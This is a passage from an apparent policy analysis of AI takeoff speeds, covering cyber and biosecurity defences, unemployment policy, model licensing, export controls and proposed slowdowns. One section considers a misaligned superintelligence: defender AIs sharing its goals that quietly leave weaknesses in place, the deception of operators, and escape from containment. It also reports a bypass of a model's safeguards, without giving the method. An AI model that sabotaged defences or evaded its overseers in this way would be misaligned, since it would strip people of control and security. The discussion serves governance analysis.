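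The evidence on the other outages is weaker. The government and most of the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft blamed a defect in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer, and said AI was not the cause. *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington* (McAfee, 2026) relays a report, based on three anonymous sources, that Wall Street executives and the NSA told members of Congress that repairs to flaws found by AI had caused the outages. The NSA case is therefore a good example of the danger of haste, but the series as a whole may not be.

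More outages are likely whether AI takeoff is gradual or abrupt. Slashdot's *US Intelligence Chief Predicts More Tech Outages As Systems Undergo Upgrades* (2026) summarises Clayton's warning that modernising old systems will cause them. DiMolfetta's *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (2026) cites former security officials who say that pressure to fix flaws quickly can also increase the risk of downtime.

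A hospital with a new patch has to decide whether to test it first. Testing for n days is worthwhile when

n × daily chance of attack × cost of an attack < reduction in the chance of an outage × cost of an outage

Suppose, with invented figures, that testing a patch for five days would cut a hospital's chance of an outage from 2% to 0.5%, that an outage would cost $1 million, and that an attack would cost $10 million. The hospital should test first if the daily chance of attack is below 0.03%, and install the patch at once if it is higher. As AI makes attacks faster and cheaper, more patches will be worth installing at once.

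The hospital can also make outages less costly. If it could restore the old version quickly, so that an outage cost only $100,000, the threshold would fall to 0.003% and it could safely install most patches sooner. Backups, staged installation and practice at working without computers take staff time every year, but they help after any kind of failure.

### Software that comes with a proof

Developers can prevent some flaws through formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program behaves as intended. This used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, working with Anthropic and its partner Theorem, proved security properties of code in 123 open-source libraries. The researchers started from existing fuzz tests. A proof covers every input of the kind it specifies, whereas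 a fuzzer can try only some inputs.

The work on Claude's proofs took a few weeks and covered 239 places where a test feeds data into a library, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs show that the test program will finish without crashing or misusing memory on any input under 64 megabytes. They apply to a simplified model of one type of computer and don't rule out other bugs in the libraries.

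With this method, nobody has to trust the AI that writes the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that a small, separately verified program checks each proof and rejects any that are invalid, so it doesn't matter if the AI makes things up. People still have to check that the proof covers the right property. For example, a valid proof that a banking program never crashes doesn't show that it sends money to the right account.

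Software companies would probably pay for most of this work, though public money might help fund code that everyone uses. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* suggests verifying widely used programs of fewer than 200,000 lines as a lower-risk option, along with other measures that give results sooner. Verified code would also prevent ordinary crashes and attacks by people without AI.

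### New encryption

A powerful enough quantum computer could break the encryption that protects most internet traffic today. Post-quantum encryption relies on mathematical problems that researchers expect to be hard for quantum computers too. The US standards agency, NIST, published its first three standards for it in 2024.

Replacing the old encryption takes years because it is built into browsers, bank cards, medical devices and satellites, and many organisations don't know everywhere they use it. In 2022 the White House set a goal of removing most of the risk from federal systems by 2035. It later estimated that this would cost taxpayers about $7.1 billion, not counting national security systems. Private companies and their customers will pay to replace the encryption in private systems.

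Organisations have reason to start switching to quantum-resistant encryption early, regardless of AI. A spy can copy encrypted messages now and read them once a suitable quantum computer exists, so a secret that has to last twenty years may already be at risk. AI could make the problem more urgent by speeding up quantum research or by finding weaknesses in encryption, including the quantum-resistant kinds. Organisations should therefore build systems that let them easily replace one encryption method with another.

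### Engineered disease

Companies that make DNA to order can check each order against a database of dangerous sequences and verify who the customer is. This counts as avoidance in Bernardi and colleagues' framework because it denies an attacker a necessary material. Many large suppliers already screen orders voluntarily and at their own expense, though they can pass the cost on to customers.

A supplier could start screening within weeks or months because suitable software exists, but governments may need years to agree on rules that apply everywhere. A rule in one country does little if customers can order from a supplier in another country that doesn't screen. Screening also deters people who have the necessary skills without AI. It can delay legitimate research if it flags too many harmless orders, so regulators should measure false alarms as well as missed threats.

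Disease surveillance matters if prevention fails. *AI Could Break Things* recommends monitoring wastewater for new viruses, along with better ventilation, vaccines that work against whole families of viruses, and spare capacity to manufacture tests and vaccines. These defences would cost far less than the trillions of dollars governments spent on Covid. Even if nobody ever used AI to design a virus, they would reduce deaths from flu and Covid and prepare countries for the next natural pandemic.

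Some of these defences would take much longer to put in place than others. A city that already has a laboratory could begin testing wastewater within months. Improving ventilation in schools and offices takes years, and the buildings' owners would have to pay for it. Researchers can't be sure when they will have a broad vaccine. Public health agencies would pay for most of the monitoring and spare factories, and might struggle to defend those budgets after several years without a major outbreak.

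### Which defences can keep up

All of these measures have time to work in a gradual takeoff, but they would be much harder to carry out in time in an abrupt one, because AI speeds up only part of each.

| Measure | What AI can speed up | What is likely to stay slow |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | Finding flaws and writing fixes | Reviewing fixes and installing them on old or critical systems |
| Formal verification | Writing proofs and correcting code | Agreeing what to prove, and replacing unverified software |
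| Post-quantum encryption | Finding old encryption and rewriting programs | Replacing cards, medical devices and other hardware |
| DNA screening | Recognising dangerous sequences | Getting every country and supplier to take part |
| Disease defences | Spotting outbreaks and designing vaccines | Clinical trials, manufacturing and building work |

The Covid vaccines show how much the slow steps in vaccine development matter. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but US regulators did not authorise it until December. An AI that designed vaccines in a minute would have saved only a few days, unless it also helped shorten the trials or build the factories.

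If governments think an abrupt takeoff is possible, they should do the slow physical and institutional work first. They could install air filters, pay for spare vaccine factories and replace hospital equipment that can't be updated, and leave more of the search for software flaws to future AI. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that governments encourage AI companies to give defenders access to the best models before similar ones become widely available. Agreeing on a list of defenders and preparing secure ways to give them access would be cheap, and would avoid wasting the first weeks of that head start.

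This order of work has only small drawbacks if takeoff turns out to be gradual. Some filters and factories might be ready earlier than necessary, and waiting for better AI to find software flaws would leave people exposed to attack. That exposure is a good reason to keep patching software now, especially where an attack could kill people.

### Defending against a superintelligence

Most of this reasoning assumes that the attackers are people with weaker AI than the defenders. If the attacker is a misaligned superintelligence, the lag no longer helps, because the attacker is the most capable system. The AI Futures Project expects security measures to fail at this stage.

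Defenders prepare for the attacks they can imagine, and a superintelligence might find others. Secure software doesn't stop anyone from bribing or deceiving the person who runs it. In an abrupt takeoff, defenders would probably rely on AI to find flaws, write patches and watch for intrusions. If those systems shared the attacker's goals, they could leave weaknesses in place. Machine-checked proofs would offer some protection, since the checker would still reject an invalid proof, but the AI could exploit something the proof didn't cover.

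Bernardi and colleagues propose measures against loss of control, but these mostly address a different danger, in which institutions gradually hand important decisions to AI. They suggest limits on automation, human oversight, audits, and removing harmful AI systems from positions of power. Removal works only while people still have enough power to do it. They also recommend investing heavily in making AI act as people wish even where nobody can supervise it effectively, which is the alignment problem that also worries the AI Futures Project.

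Narayanan and Kapoor propose limiting what a system can reach. This is more convincing for a system that is only somewhat more capable than people, or that has just escaped, than for one that already runs factories. Better security would still help early in an abrupt takeoff. If the leading company in *AI 2027* had protected its model from theft, for example, it would have had more time to examine the model.

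## Policies for jobs and incomes

Sarma and colleagues recommend providing economic support in response to observed job losses. This is reasonable if the programmes already exist, because job losses usually cause harm more slowly than a cyberattack or an epidemic, and governments already measure unemployment every month. A government without such programmes could still create them in time if the losses built up over a decade, but probably not if they happened within a year.

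### Tiers for different amounts of disruption

Anthropic has twice sorted economic policies by how badly AI might disrupt work. *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) presents nine ideas, mostly from outside experts, that the company did not necessarily endorse. Anthropic's own framework for the United States (June 2026) uses the unemployment rate as the main trigger for stronger measures.

| Disruption | Ideas collected in October 2025 | Framework of June 2026 |
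|---|---|---|
| Low | Nearly all scenarios: grants to employers who train workers, tax breaks for retraining, closing corporate tax loopholes, faster permits for data centres and power lines | About 5% unemployment: investment accounts for everyone, wage insurance, training grants, easier occupational licensing, tax credits for firms that redeploy workers, better job matching |
| Medium | Moderate acceleration: aid for workers displaced by AI, taxes on computing power or AI output | About 10% unemployment: longer unemployment insurance, help for hard-hit industries, payments for people whose benefits have run out, rules to slow displacement |
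| High | Fast-moving scenarios: public funds that own stakes in AI, a value-added tax, a low tax on business wealth | Unemployment above historical peaks: lasting income support, more public spending on work such as care and teaching, new taxes, possibly a basic income |

For every tier, Anthropic also recommends that governments collect faster and more detailed statistics on AI and jobs, set up a small unit to interpret them, and modernise the systems that pay benefits. These three foundations would be useful at any speed of takeoff and in an ordinary recession.

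Some measures in the lowest tier depend more on the speed of takeoff than their position suggests. Faster permits for data centres would help AI spread if it behaves like a normal technology, but anyone who expects an abrupt takeoff could object that faster permits would bring it sooner. The investment accounts need time to grow. At a return of 6.5% a year, a $1,000 deposit becomes about $3,500 in twenty years but only about $1,200 in three. Anthropic accepts that the accounts can't make up for permanent job losses that come soon.

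A measure can also become harmful as conditions change. Paying companies to keep their staff makes sense during a temporary shock. But if AI has permanently reduced demand for human work, the same payments could tie people's incomes more tightly to disappearing jobs. Anthropic expects to phase out some of the earlier measures in that case.

The framework covers the effects of AI that already exists or will arrive within about a year. In its summary, Anthropic acknowledged that AI progress might make some of the proposals inadequate before governments could carry them out.

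### A model of the economy in 2030

To estimate how large the shock could be, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, built a model for Anthropic that treats the economy as a collection of tasks. AI affects only knowledge work, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ about 62% of American workers. It can help people do a task or replace them, and it can create new tasks. The gain in productivity is roughly

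labour's share of income × share of tasks AI can affect × share of those for which people use it × gain per task

In the extreme scenario, AI can affect half of all tasks, people use it for 60% of those, and it more than doubles productivity each time, a gain of 0.80 on the model's logarithmic scale. The calculation is 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.144, or about 14%, close to the full model's 13.4%. GDP rises much more than that because higher returns attract investment in computers and other capital.

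Knowledge workers lose jobs because their wages don't fall fast enough to keep them all employed. Many then have to look for work in unfamiliar occupations, which takes longer.

| Result at the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
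| Unemployment, knowledge workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Knowledge workers' wages compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other workers' wages compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

In the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn about the same as they would without AI. Their share of income is 45% instead of about 60%, but the economy is a third larger. Nearly all the extra income goes to owners of capital. Fully compensating knowledge workers for their losses would take about 9% of GDP, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare combined. The economy's gain would be almost three times those losses, so it could fund the compensation if the government could collect enough of it.

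Slow growth in output doesn't guarantee an easy transition for workers, because the gains could be harder to share. Korinek and his co-authors also tried a mixed case in which AI spreads only as far as in the substantial scenario but replaces workers as readily as in the extreme one, and investment responds weakly. In that case, GDP is 7.2% higher than without AI, and protecting knowledge workers' incomes would use up 84% of the gain.

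The team doesn't assign probabilities to the scenarios. Charles Jones, one of the authors, has argued elsewhere that AI will add only modestly to growth for some time, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). Even the extreme scenario is milder than Plan A, in which few Americans still have jobs by the late 2030s. The model stops at 2030 and leaves out robots, which could take over the manual jobs that displaced office workers are supposed to move into.

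### Doubts about explosive growth, and about Anthropic

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas reject predictions of double-digit growth within the next decade. As Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, reports, they point out that becoming ten times richer in 15 years would take growth of 16.6% a year, and that the world would be a hundred times richer after 30. Moll lists five conditions for an explosion in growth:

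- Automation spreads far faster than it has in the past.
- People keep spending on whatever AI makes cheap.
- There is enough demand to absorb all the new output.
- No major cyber incident destroys trust and investment.
- AI improves itself through automated research.

Moll thinks AI insiders wrongly extrapolate from their own industry to the whole economy, as he says German industry insiders did during the 2022 gas crisis.

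The compounding argument is weaker against Anthropic's extreme scenario, which reaches 15% growth only in its final year, than against forecasts of 15 such years in a row. A more serious problem with the scenario is demand. In the model, companies can sell whatever they produce, but laid-off workers would spend less, so shops and restaurants would lose customers and some would lay off staff too. Growth could then be lower and unemployment higher than in the extreme scenario, which would make income support more urgent and harder to afford.

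Moll has also bet $40,000 that US GDP per head will not grow by 15% within any single year by the end of 2033. According to Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill and two others put up $60,000 in total, against $240,000 from Moll and a partner. If the losers pay their full stakes, betting on explosive growth is profitable on average when the chance of such growth is above 20%. MacAskill's side can therefore take the bet even if they think such growth is unlikely.

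Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that some of the economists who reviewed its draft called the extreme scenario more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show. It lets readers replace the model's assumptions with their own.

Anthropic has a financial interest here. It sells the technology that may displace workers and, according to Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), was preparing a very large share offering when it published the framework. Talk of 15% growth makes its business look more valuable.

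Anthropic's 2025 list put taxes on computing power and AI output in the middle tier. Its 2026 framework includes such taxes only in the highest tier, among options the company says it isn't ready to advocate, while taxpayers in general would pay for much of the support in the lower tiers. However, Anthropic says it will pay its fair share, and it supports rules to slow job displacement once unemployment reaches around 10%, which could reduce its sales.

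### Unemployment insurance at two speeds

Since 1970, a United States programme has extended unemployment benefits in states where unemployment is high. The extensions can start late and unevenly, so Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency ones. Anthropic suggests making extensions automatic and uniform across states.

Suppose unemployment starts at 4.5%, and a new law extends unemployment benefits from six months to twelve whenever the rate has averaged more than 6.5% over three months. These figures are invented.

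If unemployment rises by half a point a year, the extension starts after about four years. States can use that time to replace their computer systems, and Congress can change the rule if it works badly. But people who lose their jobs in the first four years get no extension, even if they need more than six months to find a new occupation. In Anthropic's "substantial" scenario, unemployment reaches only 4.6% by 2030, so the extension would never start and would cost almost nothing.

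Now suppose unemployment rises by one percentage point a month, or about 1.7 million people. The three-month average passes 6.5% in the fourth month, and the government publishes the figures in the fifth. People laid off in the first month still have two months of benefits left, so the trigger fires in time.

The payments may still arrive late. During the pandemic, many states' old systems couldn't handle the number of claims, took months to implement emergency extensions, and paid out billions of dollars improperly. If a state needs four months to reprogram its system, the extra payments begin in the ninth month, after the first people laid off have gone two months without income. If Congress also took three months to pass the extension, they would go five months without income.

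An automatic rule would remove the delay in Congress, and a modern payment system would remove most of the remaining delay. Neither costs much if takeoff is gradual. But a state can't replace its benefits system in the five months between the first layoffs and the trigger. Even if it started at the earliest economic evidence, it might not have enough time, since Anthropic's three scenarios hardly differ until the end of 2027 but differ widely two years later.

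The extension is also designed for people who will eventually find work. Research on the Great Recession and the pandemic found that longer benefits helped families keep spending and did little to discourage job searches. If the jobs never return, another six months of benefits only postpones the problem. Officials facing 10% unemployment may not know whether the jobs will return, so they would need a plan for when the extension ends. Anthropic suggests that as benefits last longer, they should move towards the same basic amount for everyone, regardless of past earnings.

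### When the unemployment rate misses the damage

Workers can lose income without losing their jobs. Korinek and his co-authors reran the extreme scenario assuming that wages adjust immediately. Knowledge workers' pay fell to 42% below what it would have been without AI, but total unemployment was 3.1%, lower than in normal times. Under the hypothetical law, the extension would never start, and an accountant who had lost two fifths of her salary would get nothing.

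Wage insurance, which temporarily tops up the pay of displaced workers who take a lower-paying job, would help some of these people. American evidence suggests that it can pay for itself, although studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. It would not help the accountant if her pay fell while she stayed in the same job.

Official unemployment statistics do not count people who have stopped looking for work. Anthropic also wants governments to watch wages, workforce participation and labour's share of income, but its framework has no thresholds for these measures and no figure for its highest tier. A government that wanted support to start automatically would have to choose these numbers, and could add a trigger based on the share of working-age adults who have jobs.

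### What independent economists favour

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* is a useful check on Anthropic's proposals. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the institute and its academic partners surveyed 69 leading economists, along with AI experts, successful forecasters and members of the public. The economists put the chance of rapid progress by 2030 at 14%. In that scenario, AI can run a company as well as a competent chief executive, and robots can do nearly all household and industrial tasks.

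Even in that case, the median economist expected annual growth of only about 3.5% and unemployment of 6% in 2030, but also expected the share of adults in the workforce to fall from 62.6% to 59.1%, partly because of ageing. If that forecast is right, millions of people could leave the workforce without triggering either the invented extension or Anthropic's second tier.

The survey's growth forecast is far below the 15% in Anthropic's extreme scenario, even though the survey's rapid scenario includes capable robots and Anthropic's doesn't. According to the full version of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), respondents disagreed more about AI's economic effects than about how capable it would become. So legislators who agree on how capable AI will be might still disagree about which tier to prepare for.

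The survey covered six policies. Retraining was the most popular among economists, with 71.8% in favour, and 62.3% supported more generous and better-run unemployment insurance. Only 37.4% of economists supported a universal basic income of $1,000 a month, compared with 47.9% of the public, and only 13.7% supported a guaranteed job for anyone who wanted one, compared with 57.1% of the public. The policy questions didn't specify a scenario, so these figures don't show what economists would support in each scenario.

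Economists surveyed about retraining expected it to raise workforce participation by half a percentage point by 2030 under the progress they thought likely, and by a full point if progress was rapid. Several doubted, however, that retraining could keep up with rapid automation. AI might learn a job before someone finishes a two-year course in it. Training nurses and skilled tradespeople is safer because, as Brookings points out, the United States already has too few of both, though very capable robots could eventually affect those jobs too.

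Economists expected better unemployment insurance to have no effect on growth or labor force participation, but some supported it because it would make people's lives more stable. Most (55.8%) also supported spending about $120 billion a year to speed up AI research. This spending is a reasonable way to raise growth if AI is a normal technology, but on the abrupt-takeoff view it could greatly increase the danger.

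As the survey described them, both of the economists' favourite policies would rely on payroll taxes. That works while most income comes from wages. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, total pay hardly changes while income from capital rises by 81%, so a payroll tax would miss nearly all the new income and make employing people more expensive relative to using AI. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) records that OpenAI has also called for governments to rely more on taxes on capital.

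Higher taxes on capital could discourage useful investment if takeoff is gradual, but a legislature might not agree on them in time if takeoff is abrupt. The legislature could instead pass them early and have them take effect only if labour's share of income fell below a set level.

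## Licensing, chip controls and pauses

A tax can be designed to take effect only if labour's share of income falls, so that nobody pays it in a takeoff that leaves wages intact. Restrictions on AI models are harder to hold in reserve, because their supporters want them to take effect before any serious harm appears. Their value also depends more on takeoff speed than the value of most other policies does. The *AI 2027* and normal-technology teams left these restrictions out of their joint statement, but the US government began using some of them in 2026.

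### Government review before release

President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), provides for a voluntary review of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft in May had allowed 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14.

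In a gradual takeoff, a month's delay does users little harm. At MacAskill and Moorhouse's tenfold pace, 30 days would contain about ten months of ordinary technological progress, so the review could give hospitals and banks valuable time to repair their systems. But, like the licence in the earlier example, the review applies only to release, not to internal use. The test also covers only hacking, so a model that was brilliant at AI research but ordinary at hacking might not be reviewed.

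The government took a much less voluntary approach on 12 June, ten days after the order, when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that such a letter can immediately require a company to get an export licence, with no public consultation. The department had already used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models worldwide, three days after releasing them. Rozenshtein says this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

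Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said this made a cyber weapon possible. But Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models already on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. If so, the export controls did little to limit attackers. Critics quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* complained that the controls had taken the best models away from defenders.

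The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day. The company had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also rejects more harmless programming requests.

People who expect an abrupt takeoff would value such a power mainly for its speed. The Commerce Department got two models withdrawn within hours, while Congress might need most of a one-year takeoff to pass a law. But the letter was badly suited to the danger of an abrupt takeoff. If Anthropic had been able to check nationalities, its American staff could have kept using the models for AI research, and foreign researchers who might have helped fix the problem would have lost access.

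In a gradual takeoff, the greater harm comes from uncertainty about what the government will do next, because companies can plan more easily for a delay of known length. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June at the government's request and did not get approval for a broad launch until about 8 July. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits like these could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals.

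The framework for what Conner (2026) calls a de facto licensing system was still unpublished in October, when he pointed out in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether companies could share those models with other governments. In an earlier article for the Center for American Progress, he had warned that an administration could secretly give its own party early access to a model before an election. That example is hypothetical, but a senior Pentagon official does see export controls as a source of leverage, according to *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026).

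Some of these problems have simple remedies. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a threshold of computing power or capability, so developers know whether officials will review their models. Conner would let the president restrict a model temporarily, provided the government disclosed the restriction, courts could review it and Congress could overturn it.

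The government also needs a standard for deciding when a failed safeguard is serious. Anthropic and several partners are drafting one based on how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone could use it and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's discovery would have scored low on the first criterion. Officials could use such a scale to decide when to intervene, but they should not let the companies set it alone.

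*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes applying laws to large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. This would make it easier to cover developers' internal use of their models. It would also spare small developers, which matters more in a gradual takeoff.

Opponents fear that any licensing law would protect the companies it regulates. Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences. In Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), Amodei replies that the effect of regulation depends on its content, and that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies. A deadline for the licensing agency's decision would limit the harm if he is wrong, because a model could go on sale after 30 days unless the agency showed a court that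 it was dangerous. For a model that could do most of a company's AI research, the law could instead require the company to wait for approval.

### Limits on open-weight models

Officials could order Anthropic to withdraw its models because the models ran on servers that Anthropic controlled. Nobody can recall an open-weight model this way. But Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

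In an abrupt takeoff, publishing a model that can do AI research on its own could be disastrous. Any group with enough chips could download it and start its own self-improvement loop, and a government that later wanted to stop the process would have to find every such group. This is a strong argument for banning the publication of such models before anyone releases one.

In a gradual takeoff, small firms would lose cheap models under the ban, and outside researchers would lose systems they can examine. The ban would also help companies that sell access to closed models. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, a hostile opinion article, accuses Amodei of using safety to restrict open-source rivals. Readers can't verify his motives, but Anthropic would gain from such a restriction regardless.

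A ban on open models in one country might not reduce the danger, because many of the best ones are Chinese. If the United States banned only American open models, many users would presumably switch to Chinese ones, leaving the country with less competition at home and little extra protection. The August framework that implements the June order does not restrict open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Officials have considered other measures, such as making American companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches.

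China may also restrict AI exports. On 16 October its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, the kind of access Washington cut off in June. It exempts technology that is already public and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. Until a final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

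If China used those licences to hold back its most dangerous models, the argument that rivals will publish everything anyway would be much weaker. But simplified licensing could become a formality, and the ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

Both camps might accept a delay more easily than a ban. Suppose a law made developers wait six months before publishing the weights of any model above a set level of skill in hacking or biology. In a twenty-year takeoff, researchers would still get the models, only six months later. In a one-year takeoff, the wait would give defenders half the takeoff to prepare. A model capable of automating AI research would still be dangerous after six months, so the law would need a trigger to extend the wait for such a model.

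American courts might also object to licensing on free-speech grounds. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless. Quick decisions and easy access to a court would be sensible protections even if weights turn out not to be speech.

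### Chips and who may use them

Computing power can be controlled earlier, since a developer needs chips before it has any weights to publish. The United States had already restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. Since 19 November 2026, a rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

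Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the open Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) attributes this to unnamed sources. Suppose that each new model is L months behind the best closed model when it comes out, and that the developer releases one every g months. Its newest model then gets steadily older until the next release, so

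average lag = L + g ÷ 2

If L is four months and g rises from six months to twelve, the average lag rises from seven months to ten. Defenders gain about three months if L stays the same and no other open developer fills the gap. That gain is useful in a one-year takeoff but very small in a twenty-year one.

If takeoff is abrupt, chips also matter because they limit how many AI systems a company can run as researchers at once. Export controls could therefore preserve an American lead that companies might use to slow down and check their systems. But the companies could instead use that lead to go faster.

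In a gradual takeoff, export controls reduce American chipmakers' sales and give China more reason to build its own chips. If China needs eight years to do so, its chips would be irrelevant in a one-year takeoff that began tomorrow. In a twenty-year takeoff, the controls would work for eight years, but China would have a chip industry beyond American control for the next twelve. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in Lawfare that export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading, though the United States could regulate AI at home without stifling competition.

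A second chip industry would also make later agreements harder to verify, since Plan A relies on very few companies being able to make advanced chips. Two people who are equally afraid of superintelligence might therefore disagree about strict export controls. Someone who expects it in 2028 might favour them, while someone who expects it in 2038 and wants a treaty first might oppose them.

Chip controls should cause less disagreement if they apply only to very large clusters and need renewal every few years. Kapoor and Narayanan already consider chip controls a modest intervention. The United States could also offer to relax the controls in return for inspections. In a gradual takeoff, this would be more useful than keeping them until they stopped working.

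### An agreed slowdown

Chip controls slow down only the rivals of the country that imposes them. On 12 September 2026, Amodei instead called for all companies to improve AI more slowly so that safety work could keep up, with independent auditors to check them, according to Isaac (2026) in the New York Times report *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly agreed that a slower pace was needed. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Amodei had warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months.

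In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), legislators behind three state AI laws also asked the companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that would last until progress on safety had clearly overtaken progress on capabilities.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes why companies struggle to slow down alone. Any company that does may lose ground to the others, even if all of them would prefer a slower race. In a true prisoner's dilemma, a company would keep racing even if it knew that everyone else had stopped. According to a Lawfare article on antitrust law, however, Anthropic has said it expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Reliable inspections might be enough if the other companies felt the same way, but an agreement would also need penalties if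 even one of them preferred to race alone.

American competition law is another obstacle, because it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit output. Six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that they had agreed to slow down. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating the pace would require an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs don't object to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

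In a gradual takeoff, subscribers could reasonably complain that they would pay the same price for products that improved more slowly, while the largest companies faced less pressure from one another. In an abrupt takeoff, several extra months of safety work would matter far more than a slightly better chatbot.

An antitrust exemption for AI companies has little support. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse, though they too propose a way to hold safety talks. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust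 Debate*, antitrust lawyer Miller thinks companies already have more room to work together on safety than the debate suggests.

Guidance is probably enough for sharing test results or warning one another about a dangerous discovery, but it is a weak basis for an agreement to stop training models. Congress could instead impose the same limit on every large developer by law, so the companies wouldn't need to agree. If that would take too long, Congress could pass in advance a narrow exemption that applied only under government supervision and ended after a few months.

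On 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the companies' own warnings. Several of the companies also face a separate suit alleging that they agreed to slow down.

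Even if the non-profits won, an order against five American companies would not stop Chinese developers, and a judge would have to decide when the five could resume. Appeals could also outlast a one-year takeoff.

In an open letter reproduced in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the Future of Life Institute calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. In principle, this would do little harm in a gradual takeoff, because people could go on using and improving ordinary AI. But nobody knows exactly which training run would produce superintelligence, so the authorities would have to stop some runs that would have produced only better ordinary AI.

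### Being able to pause

Governments could prepare to pause AI development without deciding to pause it. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down automated AI research. The statement refers to "the option to buy time" (reproduced in Zvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*) but doesn't call for a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*).

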